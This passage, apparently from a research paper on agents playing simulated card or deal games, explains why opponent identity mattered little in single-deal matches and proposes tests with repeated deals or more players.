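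Opponents may have mattered so little because every match was a single deal between two players with no memory of earlier play. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by knowing which of the simple simulated opponents it faced. The gain was negligible in every game, at most 0.05 standard deviations of the payoff. Running the same generator with repeated deals against one opponent, or with three or more players, would test whether the ranking still holds when success depends on understanding the other players.
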